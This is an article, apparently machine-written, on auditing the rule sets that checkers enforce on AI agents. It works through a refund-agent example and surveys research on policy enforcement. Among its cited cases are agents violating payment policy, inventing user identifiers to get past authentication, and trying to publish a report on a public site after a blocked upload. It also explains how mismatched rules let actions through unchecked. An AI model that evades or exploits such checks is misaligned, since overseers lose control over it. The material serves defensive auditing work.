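# Auditing an AI agent's constraints for vacuity, over-permissiveness and unrealizability

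## Approved constraint sets and three ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and a surrounding system carries them out through tools, such as a database query, a payment or an email. An organisation that deploys an agent can supervise it by approving each action as it comes or by approving a complete plan in advance. Alternatively, the overseer, the person or body that answers for the agent, can approve a set of rules, called the constraint set, and a machine checks every plan or action against them. If a step fails, the agent may then change its own plan without new approval, as long as it keeps to the rules. Such a change is called a repair.

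The safety of this arrangement depends on the rules. A rule may never apply, the rules together may allow things nobody wanted, or the agent may reach a situation where it cannot follow them all. These defects are hard to spot by reading the rules. Researchers in hardware verification, program synthesis and access control have developed methods for finding them, and an audit of a constraint set borrows from all three.

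### The refund agent

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer asks for a refund on an order, and the agent plans four steps: look up the order, verify the customer's identity, refund 120 to the card, and notify the customer. The overseer is considering six rules.

- **R1.** Pay a refund only after identity is verified.
- **R2.** Refunds above 500 need a supervisor's approval.
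- **R3.** Pay no refund while the order carries the flag "disputed".
- **R4.** Pay every refund request from a verified customer within three steps.
- **R5.** Pay to the original card, or by any method if the card gateway is down.
- **R6.** Call no tool until identity is verified.

Rules similar to R1 and R5 appear in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Its retail policy requires the agent to confirm who the user is before doing anything else, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that policy in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to PayPal when a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on it. When software checked each tool call before it ran, the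 agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Suppose the third step of the refund plan fails because the card gateway, the outside service that moves money to cards, returns an error. The agent replaces that step with, say, a bank transfer of 120. A person supervising each step would review the change. Under delegation, a checker compares the changed plan with R1 to R6 instead, and the agent goes ahead if the checker finds no violations.

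Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *CaMeLoT*. Their system turns the agent's plan into a finite map of possible states and steps, then runs a model checker, a program that searches all paths through the map for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the system sends a description of that path to the language model, which rewrites the plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the agent runs out of attempts. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a system in which the user must confirm the proposed change after a failure during execution before planning resumes.

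Overseers approve constraints because people who approve single steps soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fixed plans, on the other hand, break when circumstances change. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark where the right next action often depends on what a tool has just returned. Two defences that commit the agent to a structure laid down in advance completed none of the tasks, while agents checked call by call against a rule set completed 43 to 67%. Both sets of figures come from developers of an alternative to the method that did badly, and the testers were not guarding their own code. Still, Anthropic found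 that users reject 39% of whole plans and only 3% of single permission requests. People seem to read what they are approving when it is large and comes up rarely, which is some reason to hope that they would scrutinize a constraint set.

A checker can examine a whole plan before anything runs, as Nikolaou and colleagues do, or each call as the agent proposes it, as Zhang and colleagues do. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial call-by-call check whose rules form a "safety envelope" around the agent. A call-by-call check can miss violations of rules that require the agent to act, because it has nothing to refuse when a required call never comes. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with seven deliberately unsafe plans for an agent in a security operations centre, including one that never isolated the compromised computer.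 The whole-plan check caught all seven, and a simplified call-by-call checker caught one. They chose the rules to show this gap, so the result is weak evidence of how often it matters in practice.

### How to write a rule down

A rule has a trigger, the "if" part, and a demand, the "then" part. In R2 the trigger is a refund above 500 and the demand is a supervisor's approval. Engineers write rules in temporal logic so that a machine can check them. Each formula is about a run, which is the sequence of steps that a plan lays out or an agent carries out. At each step, simple statements such as *refund* or *verified* are either true or false. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) combine these statements, and four operators deal with time.

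| Operator | Everyday reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always: p holds now and at every later step | G ¬(refund ∧ disputed): never a refund on a disputed order |
| F p | eventually: p holds now or at some later step | F notified: the customer hears back at some point |
| X p | next: there is a next step, and p holds there | X notified: the customer hears back at the very next step |
| p U q | until: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬refund U verified: no refund until verification, which must come |

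Most rules with a trigger take the form G(trigger → demand). A deadline needs nested X's, so "p within three steps" is written X(p ∨ X(p ∨ X p)). An "until" rule such as ¬refund U verified requires verification to happen eventually, so a run where the customer gives up halfway and gets no refund breaks the rule, although nobody has done anything wrong. For "only after" rules, it is often better to keep a record of what has already happened. If *verified* becomes true when the identity check succeeds and stays true, G(refund → verified) captures the order without requiring anyone to finish the check.

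Logicians first defined these operators for runs that never end, which suits a server or a chip, but a customer conversation ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, accordingly defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence and interprets rules over finite runs. This changes what some formulas mean, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On an endless run, G F p means that p happens again and again, but on a finite run it means only that p holds at the last step, because no later step can satisfy F p. The pattern G(a → F b), "whenever a happens, b follows", keeps its meaning. X p is false at the last step whatever p is, so a rule that requires something at the next step fails if its trigger occurs at the last one. Tools built for endless runs remain usable because De Giacomo and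 Vardi give a translation. It adds a statement meaning "still running", which is true up to the end of the run and false forever after, and restricts every temporal operator to the steps where that statement is true.

Engineers sort rules into safety rules ("this never happens") and liveness rules ("this eventually happens"). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. Every violation of a safety rule has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair it. R3 is a safety rule, because once the agent has paid out on a disputed order, nothing it does later can undo the violation. With a liveness rule, every partial run still has some continuation that keeps the rule. "Every request gets paid eventually" is a liveness rule on an endless run, because payment might always still come. R4 reads like a liveness rule, but its deadline makes it a safety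 rule, since the breach is final after three steps without payment. For the refund agent, it is often more useful to note that R4 obliges the agent to do something, whereas the other five rules restrict what it may do or how. Some formulas, including "until", mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

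The agent chooses the tool calls in a run, but it does not control its environment, which consists of the customer, the card gateway, the order database and the supervisor. An assumption is a condition the environment is expected to meet, such as the database answering every query. A guarantee is a condition the agent must meet. Together they form a conditional that requires the agent to keep the guarantees if the assumptions hold. If the environment breaks an assumption, the conditional requires nothing of the agent, so an overseer who assumes too much about the environment weakens the rules without changing any guarantee.

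Auditors do much of the checking with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that there are none. Given "the amount is above 100 and below 500", it returns a value such as 120, and given "the amount is above 500 and below 100", it returns "unsatisfiable". Auditors usually test a rule set by having the solver search for problems. Zhang and colleagues have it look for a situation that the rules allow but that violates a stated safety condition. Any solution is a counterexample, and the rules then need revision. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such situation exists among those their model can describe. A "satisfiable" result is therefore bad when the search is for a violation and good when it is for a way to keep the rules.

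### Vacuous, over-permissive, unrealizable

A rule is **vacuous** over a set of runs if every run satisfies it and some part of the rule makes no difference to whether they do. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, restates a precise test from model checking. The test takes a rule φ that the system satisfies and replaces a part ψ with a fresh statement x, which can be true or false at each step. If the system satisfies the altered rule for every pattern of values x can take, written ∀x.φ[ψ ← x], then ψ made no difference and the system satisfies φ vacuously.

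Suppose the shop also required a countersignature on every refund by cheque, but the agent had no tool for writing cheques. Every run would satisfy that rule, because the agent could never issue a refund by cheque. Every run would still satisfy it if the countersignature were replaced with any other requirement. Whether a rule is vacuous depends on which runs are checked. A rule about chargebacks may be vacuous in last month's logs because no chargebacks occurred, yet it could still apply next month. The cheque rule is vacuous in every run this agent could produce.

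A rule or set of rules is inherently vacuous, meaning vacuous whatever system it applies to, if a simpler one is equivalent to it. For example, "if the refund went to a card, notify the customer" and "if the refund did not go to a card, notify the customer" are together equivalent to "after a refund, notify the customer", so the condition about the card is unnecessary. Fisman and colleagues argue that such patterns are common in real specifications, where different people write different rules and nobody sees how the rules relate.

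A vacuous rule is easy to confuse with a redundant one, which the other rules already imply. Suppose the overseer added "refunds above 1,000 need a supervisor's approval" to R2. The addition is redundant because R2 already covers every such refund. It is not vacuous in a shop that pays refunds of that size, because a refund of 1,200 triggers it and the approval it requires matters. Fisman and colleagues treat redundancy as a special case of inherent vacuity, since the set without the extra rule is simpler and equivalent, but that classification applies to the set rather than to the individual rule. The overseer can delete a redundant rule without losing protection as long as the other rules stay as they are, whereas a vacuous rule may never have provided the protection the overseer was counting on.

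A constraint set is **over-permissive** if its permit set, meaning everything it allows, contains at least one action or plan that the overseer did not mean to allow. The size of the permit set doesn't matter. Rules that let an agent notify customers by email, text message or phone are flexible rather than over-permissive if the overseer is content with all three. A constraint set that allows far fewer actions is still over-permissive if one of them is unwanted.

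The retail policy in τ-bench allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but the formal condition that Kamath and colleagues wrote accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool itself rejects cards that are not already in the customer's account, the formula allows more than the policy does. Larger gaps are common in daily use. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 nearly half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written standing permissions for shell commands, and that most of these permissions were of the type "any Python command", which in practice lets the agent run nearly anything.

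No solver can find this defect from the rules alone, because the rules contain only what the overseer wrote, and the defect is a difference between that and what the overseer meant. Someone has to state the intention separately so that the permit set can be compared with it.

**Unrealizable.** A constraint set is satisfiable if at least one course of events follows all its rules, even if that requires the environment to cooperate. It is realizable if the agent can respond to events as they unfold in a way that follows the rules whatever the environment does. Otherwise it is unrealizable, and the environment can behave in a way that forces the agent to break a rule, which is called a counterstrategy.

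The rule "the customer confirms the amount within two steps" is satisfiable, since many customers would confirm. It is unrealizable as a demand on the agent, because the customer can close the chat window and the agent cannot prevent it. The same rule could be acceptable as an assumption about customers, though it may be untrue. An unsatisfiable set, such as "notify every customer" together with "send no messages", fails whatever the agent and customers do. Every unsatisfiable set is unrealizable, but many satisfiable sets are unrealizable too, and a quick satisfiability check misses them. A solver that looks for a run keeping all the rules picks the customer's moves as well as the agent's, so it can pick moves in which the customer cooperates. The run it returns shows that the rules can all be kept, but not that the agent can ensure they are.

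A constraint set that only forbids the agent's own actions is always realizable, because the agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. A set can become unrealizable when a rule requires the agent to act or holds it responsible for what others do.

### What "pass" leaves out

Most checkers return one of two verdicts. "Pass" may mean that a rule's trigger occurred and the agent met the demand. It may also mean that a vacuous rule's trigger never occurred, or that an over-permissive set let the agent do something no rule covers. The overseer sees the same verdict in all three cases, and the checker hasn't malfunctioned in any of them, since the rules as written hold. Dantas and colleagues describe the general hazard that a model checker can pass an unsafe plan when its formula misses the intended meaning.

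*Veritas* (2026) measured something close to this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks where a program decides whether the agent has succeeded. For 146 airline and banking tasks, the researchers ran that program on correct solutions, slightly wrong ones and runs in which the agent did nothing. It judged every run correctly on 89 tasks. On 33, it rejected the idle run but accepted at least one slightly wrong solution, which is over-permissiveness on a small scale. On some others, it gave correct and idle runs the same verdict. These programs grade finished tasks and are not constraint sets, but they fail in the same way, and whoever wrote them presumably meant them to separate correct runs from incorrect ones.

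Unlike vacuity and over-permissiveness, unrealizability eventually produces refusals that somebody will notice. But it can stay hidden for a long time, because every run passes until the environment does something that leaves the agent no way to satisfy the constraints.

### Why repair makes the defects costlier

A vacuous rule does limited harm while a person reads each step, because that person may catch what the rule was supposed to catch. Once repairs are approved automatically, no one is there to do so. If a trigger depends on an event that the agent's tools never report, a repair that should set it off goes through anyway.

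Over-permissive rules also become more harmful when an agent has to repair its plan. The original plan usually follows the obvious route, and an overseer who reviews it may conclude that the rules are about right. When that route fails, repairs take the agent into parts of the permit set that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic reports such a case from its own offices. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. A rule that required only that colleagues be able to open the report would have allowed the agent to publish it there.

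Refusals can also push an agent into workarounds. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a checker to screen the actions of two small open-weight models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Most violations by the more successful agents involved made-up user identifiers, which got them past the authentication requirement. Stronger models with a stricter checker may do much better. The checker in this experiment was a language model reading the policy, whereas the solver-based check of Kamath and colleagues stopped every violation and slightly raised task completion, from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. But a solver enforces only what the formula contains, so if the formula accepts any well-formed identifier, an invented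 one will pass.

If a constraint set is unrealizable, a human supervisor who sees that the rules cannot all be kept can make an exception or call the customer. A delegated agent instead proposes one repair after another, and the checker rejects them all until the agent reaches a limit on attempts. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking for manual approval after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session, which returns the decision to the tired reviewer the arrangement was meant to relieve. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the system allowed three attempts per turn and then accepted the last proposal by default, even if it broke the rules.

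## Writing the rules against the agent's real tools

R1 to R6 are English sentences, but a checker works on tool calls such as `issue_refund(order_id, amount, method)`. Someone has to translate the sentences into checks on those calls, and any mistake in the translation carries over into every later test. The translation starts with the wording of the rules, then covers the terms they use, the people and systems those terms refer to, and the tools each rule governs.

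### Ambiguities in the prose

A language model can turn policy prose into formal rules in minutes. Where the prose allows two readings, the model picks one, and the overseer may never learn that there was a choice. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench for such places. Cao checked whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on something the policy never states. The search found 17 loopholes, which are points where a competent agent could use the text to defend more than one action. Fifteen were in the airline policy. The table sorts the loopholes into Cao's five categories and adds a similar question about the refund rules.

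| Category | Loopholes | Example from the airline policy | Question about the refund rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy is silent on the situation | 4 | The agent may not modify a basic economy booking. May it cancel the booking and make a new one? | R5: what if the customer paid by gift card, so that there is no original card? |
| Silent on an edge case | 6 | The agent may compensate for a delay after changing or cancelling the booking. What if the customer wants to keep it? | R4: does the deadline still run if the customer withdraws the request? |
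| Implicit precondition: a rule uses a concept the policy never defines | 4 | A customer may cancel a booking made in the last 24 hours. Counted from when? | R5: is the gateway "down" after a single error? |
| Compositional ambiguity: each rule is clear, but not whether the agent may apply them in sequence | 3 | The agent may upgrade a basic economy booking, and may modify an economy one. May it do the first to enable the second? | R2 and R5: a supervisor approves 600 to a card, then the gateway fails. Does the approval cover a bank transfer? |
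| Conflicting clauses | 0 | The only candidate was an error in the benchmark's answer key | R3 and R4: what if a verified customer asks for a refund on a disputed order? |

Cao classifies none of the 17 as a plain contradiction between two rules, so software that checks only for contradictions would probably have missed them all.

Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a loophole. Three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) succeeded in 37% of their runs on those tasks and 51% on the others. The gap is weak evidence, since seven tasks are few and several of Kimi's runs ended in tool errors before reaching the disputed clause. The transcripts are more convincing, because GPT-5 and Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would allow a flight change, while Kimi still applied the basic economy restriction. An overseer who approved that policy could see the agent's behavior change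 just because someone swapped the model.

Neither of the two retail loopholes affected any task. One left unclear whether a customer can cancel or return an order after modifying it, but this never came up because modifying an order changed its status and the tools then rejected all further changes. The airline tools check much less, and the airline policy warns that the booking system does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. An auditor should read the policy alongside the tools and note which policy gaps only the tools close, because those gaps reopen if someone changes the tools.

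The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. In one task the simulated customer now asks for the upgrade, and in another the customer refuses it, so the two tasks have opposite correct answers under the same ambiguous clause. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, which would also settle future cases.

Suppose the overseer of the refund agent does this for four of the questions in the table. Orders without a card go to a human employee, and withdrawing a request ends its deadline. The gateway counts as down only when its status service reports an outage. An approval covers one amount sent to one destination. The overseer leaves the question about R3 and R4 open for now, because the best answer may depend on the other rules.

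### A wrong vocabulary passes every later check

Each formal rule uses a fixed vocabulary of statements, such as *verified* and *disputed*. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) shows how a poor choice of vocabulary can defeat every later step. The system has a reviewer approve the vocabulary, then writes access rules in Cedar, the language behind AWS's call-by-call check. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through a web app, and one requirement is that band members may download any track.

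One vocabulary gives each user a role, and the rule becomes "the user's role is 'band member'", which lets a member of any band download the album. A better vocabulary records which album a track is on, which band an album belongs to and who is in each band. The rule then becomes "the user is a member of this album's band". Both rules are well formed, and both allow some requests and refuse others. If the reviewer accepts the first vocabulary, the software compares the finished policy with a requirement that contains the same mistake, and the policy passes. Vatsa and colleagues conclude that a reviewer has to catch the error in the vocabulary, because no later check can detect it.

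The refund agent has a similar problem with *verified*. If the word means only that the customer has passed an identity check, R1 allows Ms Lee to prove who she is and then request a refund on Mr Novak's order. Agents do attempt calls like this. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) placed a checker between five fairly small Qwen models and the tools of τ²-bench. Of the 1,702 calls the checker stopped, 268 would have acted on something that did not belong to the customer. *Verified* should therefore mean that the person in this conversation has passed the identity check as the buyer of this order.

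*Approved* needs the same care. Sankar and colleagues tie each customer confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at the time, and let the agent use it only once. If the refund agent's approvals work this way, a supervisor's approval of a 600 refund to a card will not cover a bank transfer that the agent substitutes during a repair.

Stronger verification of the checker doesn't help if the rules use a bad vocabulary. Sankar and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to prove that their checker evaluates rules exactly as the logic defines them. A language model drafted those rules from the policy, and people corrected them by hand. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't catch errors from that step.

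### Who controls each statement

For each statement, the auditor also records who can make it true: the agent, the customer, the supervisor or an outside system. The checker in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record by linking every message, tool call and tool result to the participant that produced it. The record for the refund agent could look like this.

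| Statement | Who controls it | Where the checker reads it |
|---|---|---|
| *request*: the customer has asked for a refund on this order | Customer | Refund form in the chat window |
| *verified*: this person has passed the check as the order's buyer | Customer, by answering correctly | Result of the identity check |
| *approved*: a supervisor has approved this amount to this destination | Supervisor | Approval system |
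| *disputed*: the order carries the flag | Outside system | Order record |
| *gateway_down*: the status service reports an outage | Outside system | Status service |
| *refund*, with its amount and method | Agent | Arguments of the refund call |
| *notified*: the agent has sent the customer a notice | Agent | The notification call |

*Verified* is easy to misclassify. The agent starts the identity check, but the result depends on the customer's answers. An auditor who listed *verified* as under the agent's control would assume that the agent can verify anyone at will, and rules that need a cooperative customer would then wrongly pass a realizability test.

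The agent and the user can have different tools. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, only the customer can use the tools that operate the customer's phone. Agents kept calling these tools anyway, and those calls make up nearly all of the 551 that Sankar and colleagues' checker blocked as invalid. If a rule requires restarting the phone, the agent can only ask the customer to do it.

The last column of the table matters for security. If a checker relies on the agent to report a customer's consent, a forged note that deceives the agent will also get past the checker. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by reading facts from the company's own records. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. But people can influence even genuine records. Yu and colleagues point out that if a bank's rule allows payments to anyone in the transaction history,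 a stranger can qualify by sending the account holder money. For R5, the checker should therefore take the original card from the order's payment record, because customers can often edit the cards in their profiles.

### Tying rules to tools and arguments

Next, the auditor connects each rule to the tool schema, the machine-readable list of the tools an agent can call and the arguments each accepts. Suppose the refund agent has six tools. `get_order`, `verify_identity` and `gateway_status` only read information, while `request_approval`, `issue_refund` and `notify_customer` change something.

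Yu and colleagues store a rule as a record with an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until it holds. In this format, R1 is a precondition on `issue_refund` with the condition *verified*. R2 and R5 are preconditions on the same tool that also depend on its `amount` and `method` arguments. R3 forbids `issue_refund` while *disputed* holds, and R6 is a precondition on all six tools. R4 doesn't fit the format, because it requires a call and these rules can only block calls.

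A rule that forbids a tool without checking its arguments can be too broad. In τ²-bench, a single airline tool changes both flights and cabins. Yu and colleagues' software turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule forbidding that tool, although the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. In otherwise successful runs, the rule would have refused 15 calls, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. A rule that compared the flights in the call with those already booked would have allowed these changes.

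Some requirements never become rules. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement in the prose policy has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Yu and colleagues' software drew candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and produced no rule about where refunds may go. Of the 40 violations that got past the finished retail rules, 21 fell under the refund clause or another clause with no rule. Most of the others fell under the rule that customers must confirm changes, which did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

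### Checks on one rule at a time

Once rules have this form, ordinary code can find many of their defects. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a written policy into such rules. A language model, the open-weight gemma-4-26B, reads the policy five times and proposes candidates, and a short algorithm then tests each candidate. The algorithm uses the tool schema, a list of the tools that change something, and a vocabulary of conditions that a person has prepared. For each condition, that person also records which tools can clear it, so that the rule stops blocking, and which arguments it reads. The algorithm takes these steps:

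1. Look up the condition in the vocabulary and reject the rule if it is missing. The vocabulary also determines whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote its rules freely and some of them blocked exactly what the policy permits.
2. Reject the rule if clearing its condition takes a tool that the agent does not have. One airline candidate required authentication, but the airline agent has no authentication tool, so nothing could ever have lifted the block.
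3. Remove any guarded tools that do not exist. A rule that guards "all tools" survives only if its condition is of a kind that makes sense for every tool.
4. If the condition is a customer's confirmation, keep only the tools that change something. One candidate covered eight read-only airline tools, so the agent would have needed permission even to check a flight's status.
5. Remove every tool that accepts none of the arguments the condition reads.
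6. Remove every tool that can clear the condition, since the rule would otherwise block the way to satisfy it.
7. Reject the rule if it has no tools left. Otherwise, pass it on.

Candidates that pass go to a majority vote across the five readings, and another check looks for rules that require contradictory states for the same tool. The structural defects were common.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
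|---|---|---|
| No available tool can clear the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule guards "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| The rule guards a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

These are shares of raw candidates. The model read each policy five times, so the same mistake can be counted up to five times, and only ten airline rules and five retail rules remained at the end. To see what would have reached the agent without the checks, Yu and colleagues drew a new pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and ran it through the compiler with different checks switched off. With no checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. With every check on, the compiler produced eight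 airline rules and four retail rules, and all of them could function. That result is close to guaranteed, because the researchers' test for whether a rule can function looks for the same faults as the checks. The result with no checks is more informative, because it shows how often the faults occur in unchecked rules.

Rules extracted by a stronger model still need checking. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model to extract the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidates referred to an argument that the tool does not take. Another rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have blocked every call. The compiler is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun it, but the researchers have published the enforced rules and the reports behind the counts.

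### When a mismatched rule fails open

The effect of an argument mismatch depends on the type of rule. Suppose a condition reads the argument `recipient`, the tool has no such argument, and the checker treats the missing value as false. A precondition is then never met, so it fails closed by blocking every call to the tool, and somebody complains when legitimate work stops. A prohibition with the same mismatch fails open because it never takes effect, and every call goes through as if the agent were behaving well.

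*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes this asymmetry in a passage that the security blog Shostack + Friends reproduces. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block access, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. For its Slack messaging tasks, the compiler produced a rule against sending anything to an unknown recipient. The rule checked only the `recipient` argument, which the tools for posting to a channel or inviting a user don't have, so it had no effect on them. In two other sets of tasks, the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, and the one-letter difference disabled the rule.

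With the mismatched rule, attacks succeeded through an executed call in 15 of the 105 combinations of user task and attack. The compiler then replaced the condition with a broader one, which checks whatever argument names the target and blocks any target that the user did not name. No attack succeeded after that, but the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. With no rules, it was 90.5%. Ordinary work in Slack often involves posting to a channel or opening a link that the agent has just read about, and the rule does not distinguish this from an attack.

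The broader condition is stricter than the original, so the original rule would have reduced success by less than this drop if it had worked. Even so, an overseer who saw only the 57.1% would have underestimated how much the rules reduce success, because part of that figure depended on one rule never taking effect.

Policy languages treat missing information differently, so the overseer needs to know how the checker handles it. Palumbo and colleagues' system treats anything the checker cannot derive from its recorded facts as false. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error. Ignoring a permission can cause a request to be denied, while ignoring a prohibition can cause one to be allowed. Sankar and colleagues treat missing or malformed data as an error and refuse the call, whatever the type of rule.

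R3, the refund agent's only prohibition, will let a refund through if the order record lacks the dispute flag and the checker treats missing values as false. The overseer could restate R3 as a precondition, "pay a refund only if the record shows that there is no dispute", so that a missing flag blocks the refund. NOMOS's argument check would not reveal the problem, because it compares a condition with the arguments a tool accepts and ignores the fields the tool returns. The condition *disputed* passes because it needs an order number, which `issue_refund` takes as an argument.

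### R6 blocks the tool it depends on

R6 forbids every tool call until identity is verified. Only `verify_identity` can make *verified* true, and R6 blocks that tool too, so the agent can never call any tool. Step 6 of the algorithm finds this at once. NOMOS's language model made the same mistake with the authentication rule in τ²-bench's retail policy. Four of the 53 candidates blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication.

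Solver-based tests could easily miss the defect. Under R6, no customer is ever verified, so R4 never requires a payment. An agent that calls no tools therefore satisfies all six rules whatever its environment does. This makes the set satisfiable and even realizable, although such an agent is useless.

NOMOS repairs such a rule by removing only the tools that clear its condition. For R6, that would release `verify_identity` and leave `get_order` blocked. But the refund agent looks up the order first, and if the identity check relies on details from the order, the agent would still be stuck. The person who prepares the vocabulary would have to list `get_order` as well. It is simpler to narrow R6 to the tools that change something:

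- **R6, revised.** Call no state-changing tool until identity is verified.

As a formula, this is G((request_approval ∨ issue_refund ∨ notify_customer) → verified). It works only while the tool schema lists `verify_identity` as read-only. If the shop switched to one-time codes and reclassified the tool as state-changing, the deadlock would return. The auditor should therefore repeat step 6 whenever the schema changes.

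The revision lets the agent read an order before it knows who is asking, so it could repeat the delivery address in the chat. None of the six rules would stop it, because a chat reply is not a tool call. Sankar and colleagues' checker has the same limit. In the customer-service and travel tasks of another benchmark, attacks that caused harm through the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the checker, compared with 41.0% without it. The shop could reduce the risk by having `get_order` return only what the identity check needs until the customer passes it.

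### Rules that pass alone and block each other

Yu and colleagues argue that finding these defects takes no prover, solver or language model, which is true of the defects in the table because every step of the algorithm only compares lists of names. But their claim covers only the kinds of defect that turned up in two policies, and they acknowledge that the algorithm misses an important one. Two rules can each pass every check and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that the other needs. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning.

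The same could happen to the refund agent. Suppose the overseer adds a rule that blocks `verify_identity` until a supervisor has approved the refund. The revised R6 already blocks `request_approval` until the customer is verified. Each rule passes step 6 because it doesn't block the tool that would satisfy its own condition, but together they keep the agent from ever paying a refund.

An auditor can find this deadlock without a solver by starting with the tools that no rule blocks, marking every condition those tools can clear, adding the tools that this releases, and repeating until nothing changes. Any tool left over is permanently blocked. *Agentproof* (2026) describes comparable checks on whole graphs of an agent's workflow, also without a solver. In a benchmark of 18 workflows with planted defects, these checks found faults such as dead ends and unreachable exits in five. The joint deadlock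 therefore shows a weakness in NOMOS's rule-by-rule approach more than a need for heavier auditing tools.

However, because NOMOS compares names, it would treat "above 500" and "above 1,000" as unrelated conditions and miss that the second implies the first. Finding redundant or contradictory conditions takes software that can reason about what they mean. Palumbo and colleagues propose running such an analysis on their rules before deployment. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) run one automatically each time a language model drafts a set of Cedar rules, and send the draft back if conflicts make the rules impossible to satisfy.

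The step-by-step search for blocked tools also assumes that a tool always returns the result the agent needs, and that a condition stays satisfied once met. Both assumptions can be wrong, because a customer can fail the identity check, a supervisor can refuse, and in NOMOS each confirmation covers only one change. Whether the agent can still keep its rules then depends on what others do, so a test must treat them as opponents in a game.

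## Finding rules that constrain nothing

A rule can fit the tool schema and still never stop the agent from doing anything. Its trigger may never occur, or a mistake in the formula may make it true of every run. An auditor can use a solver to search for such rules before there is any plan to check, and search again with a model of what the agent and its environment can do.

### Five tests that need no plan

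Each test in the table uses the solver to search for a run of a certain kind, and a result of "unsatisfiable" always indicates a problem. φ is the rule under test and ψ is a part of it. The facts are a short list of statements about the tools and their data, such as "*verified* becomes true only after a successful call to `verify_identity`".

| Test | The solver looks for | "Unsatisfiable" means |
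|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A run that keeps φ | No run can keep the rule |
| Tautology | A run that breaks φ | No run can break the rule |
| Dead trigger | A run that fits the facts and on which the trigger occurs | The rule never applies |
| Redundancy | A run that keeps the other rules and breaks φ | The other rules already imply it |
| Idle part | A run that keeps φ but breaks φ with a fresh statement x in place of ψ | ψ makes no difference |

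The tests that take the least computation come first, and the idle-part test comes last because it takes one query for every part of every rule. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a similar sequence for software that controls machines. Testing for contradictions before redundancy also prevents false alarms. Contradictory rules imply every formula, so if two rules clash, the redundancy test will flag all the others as superfluous. The auditor should therefore run the contradiction test on the whole set as well as on each rule.

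Tautologies usually come from small mistakes in temporal logic. Fisman and colleagues give the example of a beginner who wants to write "once the error signal is on, it stays on forever" and writes G(error → (error U error)). An "until" formula is true now if its second part is true now, so *error U error* is true whenever *error* is, and no run can break the rule. The correct version is G(error → G error).

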